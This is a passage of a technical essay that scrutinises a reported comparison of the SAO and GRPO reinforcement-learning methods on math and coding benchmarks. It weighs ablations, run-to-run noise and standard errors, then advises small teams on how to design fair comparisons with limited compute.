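| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO with the clipping rule only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 |
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

On AIME 2025, SAO leads plain GRPO by 13.1 points, but 9.3 points come from the clipping rule, which GRPO can also use. On the other three sets, the rule accounts for 65% to 80% of the lead. Part of the rule's benefit comes from longer training, because plain GRPO's scores are the last ones before its early collapse, whereas SAO trained stably for about 1,000 steps. After 400 steps, SAO had reached only 89.8 on AIME.

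Single rollouts and the critic account for the remaining lead of about 4 points on each set. Most of that lead seems to depend on how the team trained the critic. When the team updated the critic once per policy update instead of twice, SAO scored 95.0 on AIME and 69.8 on BeyondAIME. When the team trained all the critic's layers, SAO scored 90.6 and 74.5. Each of these versions did worse than GRPO with the clipping rule on one of the two sets, so a slightly worse critic could have reversed the result.

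The pattern is also odd, because training all the layers lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME, while the slower updates did more harm on BeyondAIME. There may be a good reason, but differences between training runs could also produce this. It's hard to tell because the tables give one score per method and no spread across runs.

Test noise is a smaller worry in mathematics. The team averaged 16 passes on every set except BeyondAIME, which got four. AIME has 30 problems, so each method gave 480 answers, and SAO's 3.8-point lead over GRPO is about 18 of them. A single problem that SAO always solved and GRPO never did would account for 16 of those 18, but the similar leads on the other sets make that explanation less likely.

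The coding result is weaker. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO with the clipping rule solved 27.0%. If each score p comes from one independent pass, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 2.0 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so SAO's 2.8-point lead is roughly one standard error.

Hou and colleagues don't report how many passes they ran on this benchmark. Both scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks (149 and 135), as they would with single passes, though averages over several passes can also do so by chance.

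Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error somewhat, because tasks that both methods solved or both failed cancel out. If the methods disagreed on D tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √D / 500. SAO's lead of 14 tasks would exceed two standard errors only if D were below 50, or 10% of the tasks. But *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents on web development, found that even two runs of the same model disagreed on 11.5% of tasks. Two different models would probably disagree on more.

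*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of its agents ten times on these 500 tasks. For agents that solved 31% to 34% of the tasks, single-pass scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points. With that much noise, SAO's lead is 1.3 to 2.0 standard errors. By the paper's formula, five passes per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 2.8 points, even with a standard deviation of 1.5. This would test whether these two trained models differ, but not whether SAO would win again after retraining.

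Several other steps are incomplete. Hou and colleagues matched the batch size, but not the compute for the critic's pretraining and double updates, and they did not count the processor time that single rollouts save. They tested only one model family and one batch size, which is small enough to favour a critic. The benchmarks measure only whether answers are correct. The tables are strong evidence for the clipping rule, moderate evidence for the critic in mathematics and weak evidence for it in coding.

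### What a small team can do

Testing two methods at two task lengths and two batch sizes, on two model families with three seeds each, already takes 48 training runs. A team with enough compute for only six should still state what the removed component does and set the test's limits in advance, since neither takes any compute.

The next priority is to get the fuller method working. A team can start from published settings and try to reproduce one published score. If it can't reproduce the score, its own comparison will probably be unfair to the fuller method, however many seeds it uses.

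The team can then use the six runs for three seeds of each method, on the longest tasks it can afford, with a model small enough to make this possible. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, this design can reliably detect a gap of about 4.6 points, so it will catch a serious failure but miss a one-point loss. If the team can afford one more pair of runs, testing a second model family is probably more useful than adding a fourth seed.

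Extra test passes usually take far less compute than extra training, so it makes sense to run ten on any small benchmark. Saving the result for every task allows a paired comparison of the methods later. Reading 50 transcripts from each method takes an afternoon and would have shown that R1-Zero mixed languages.

If the team still can't tell from the results which method is better, it can reasonably choose the one that takes less compute. It should keep the old component's code working and report the smallest drop in performance that the test could have detected.
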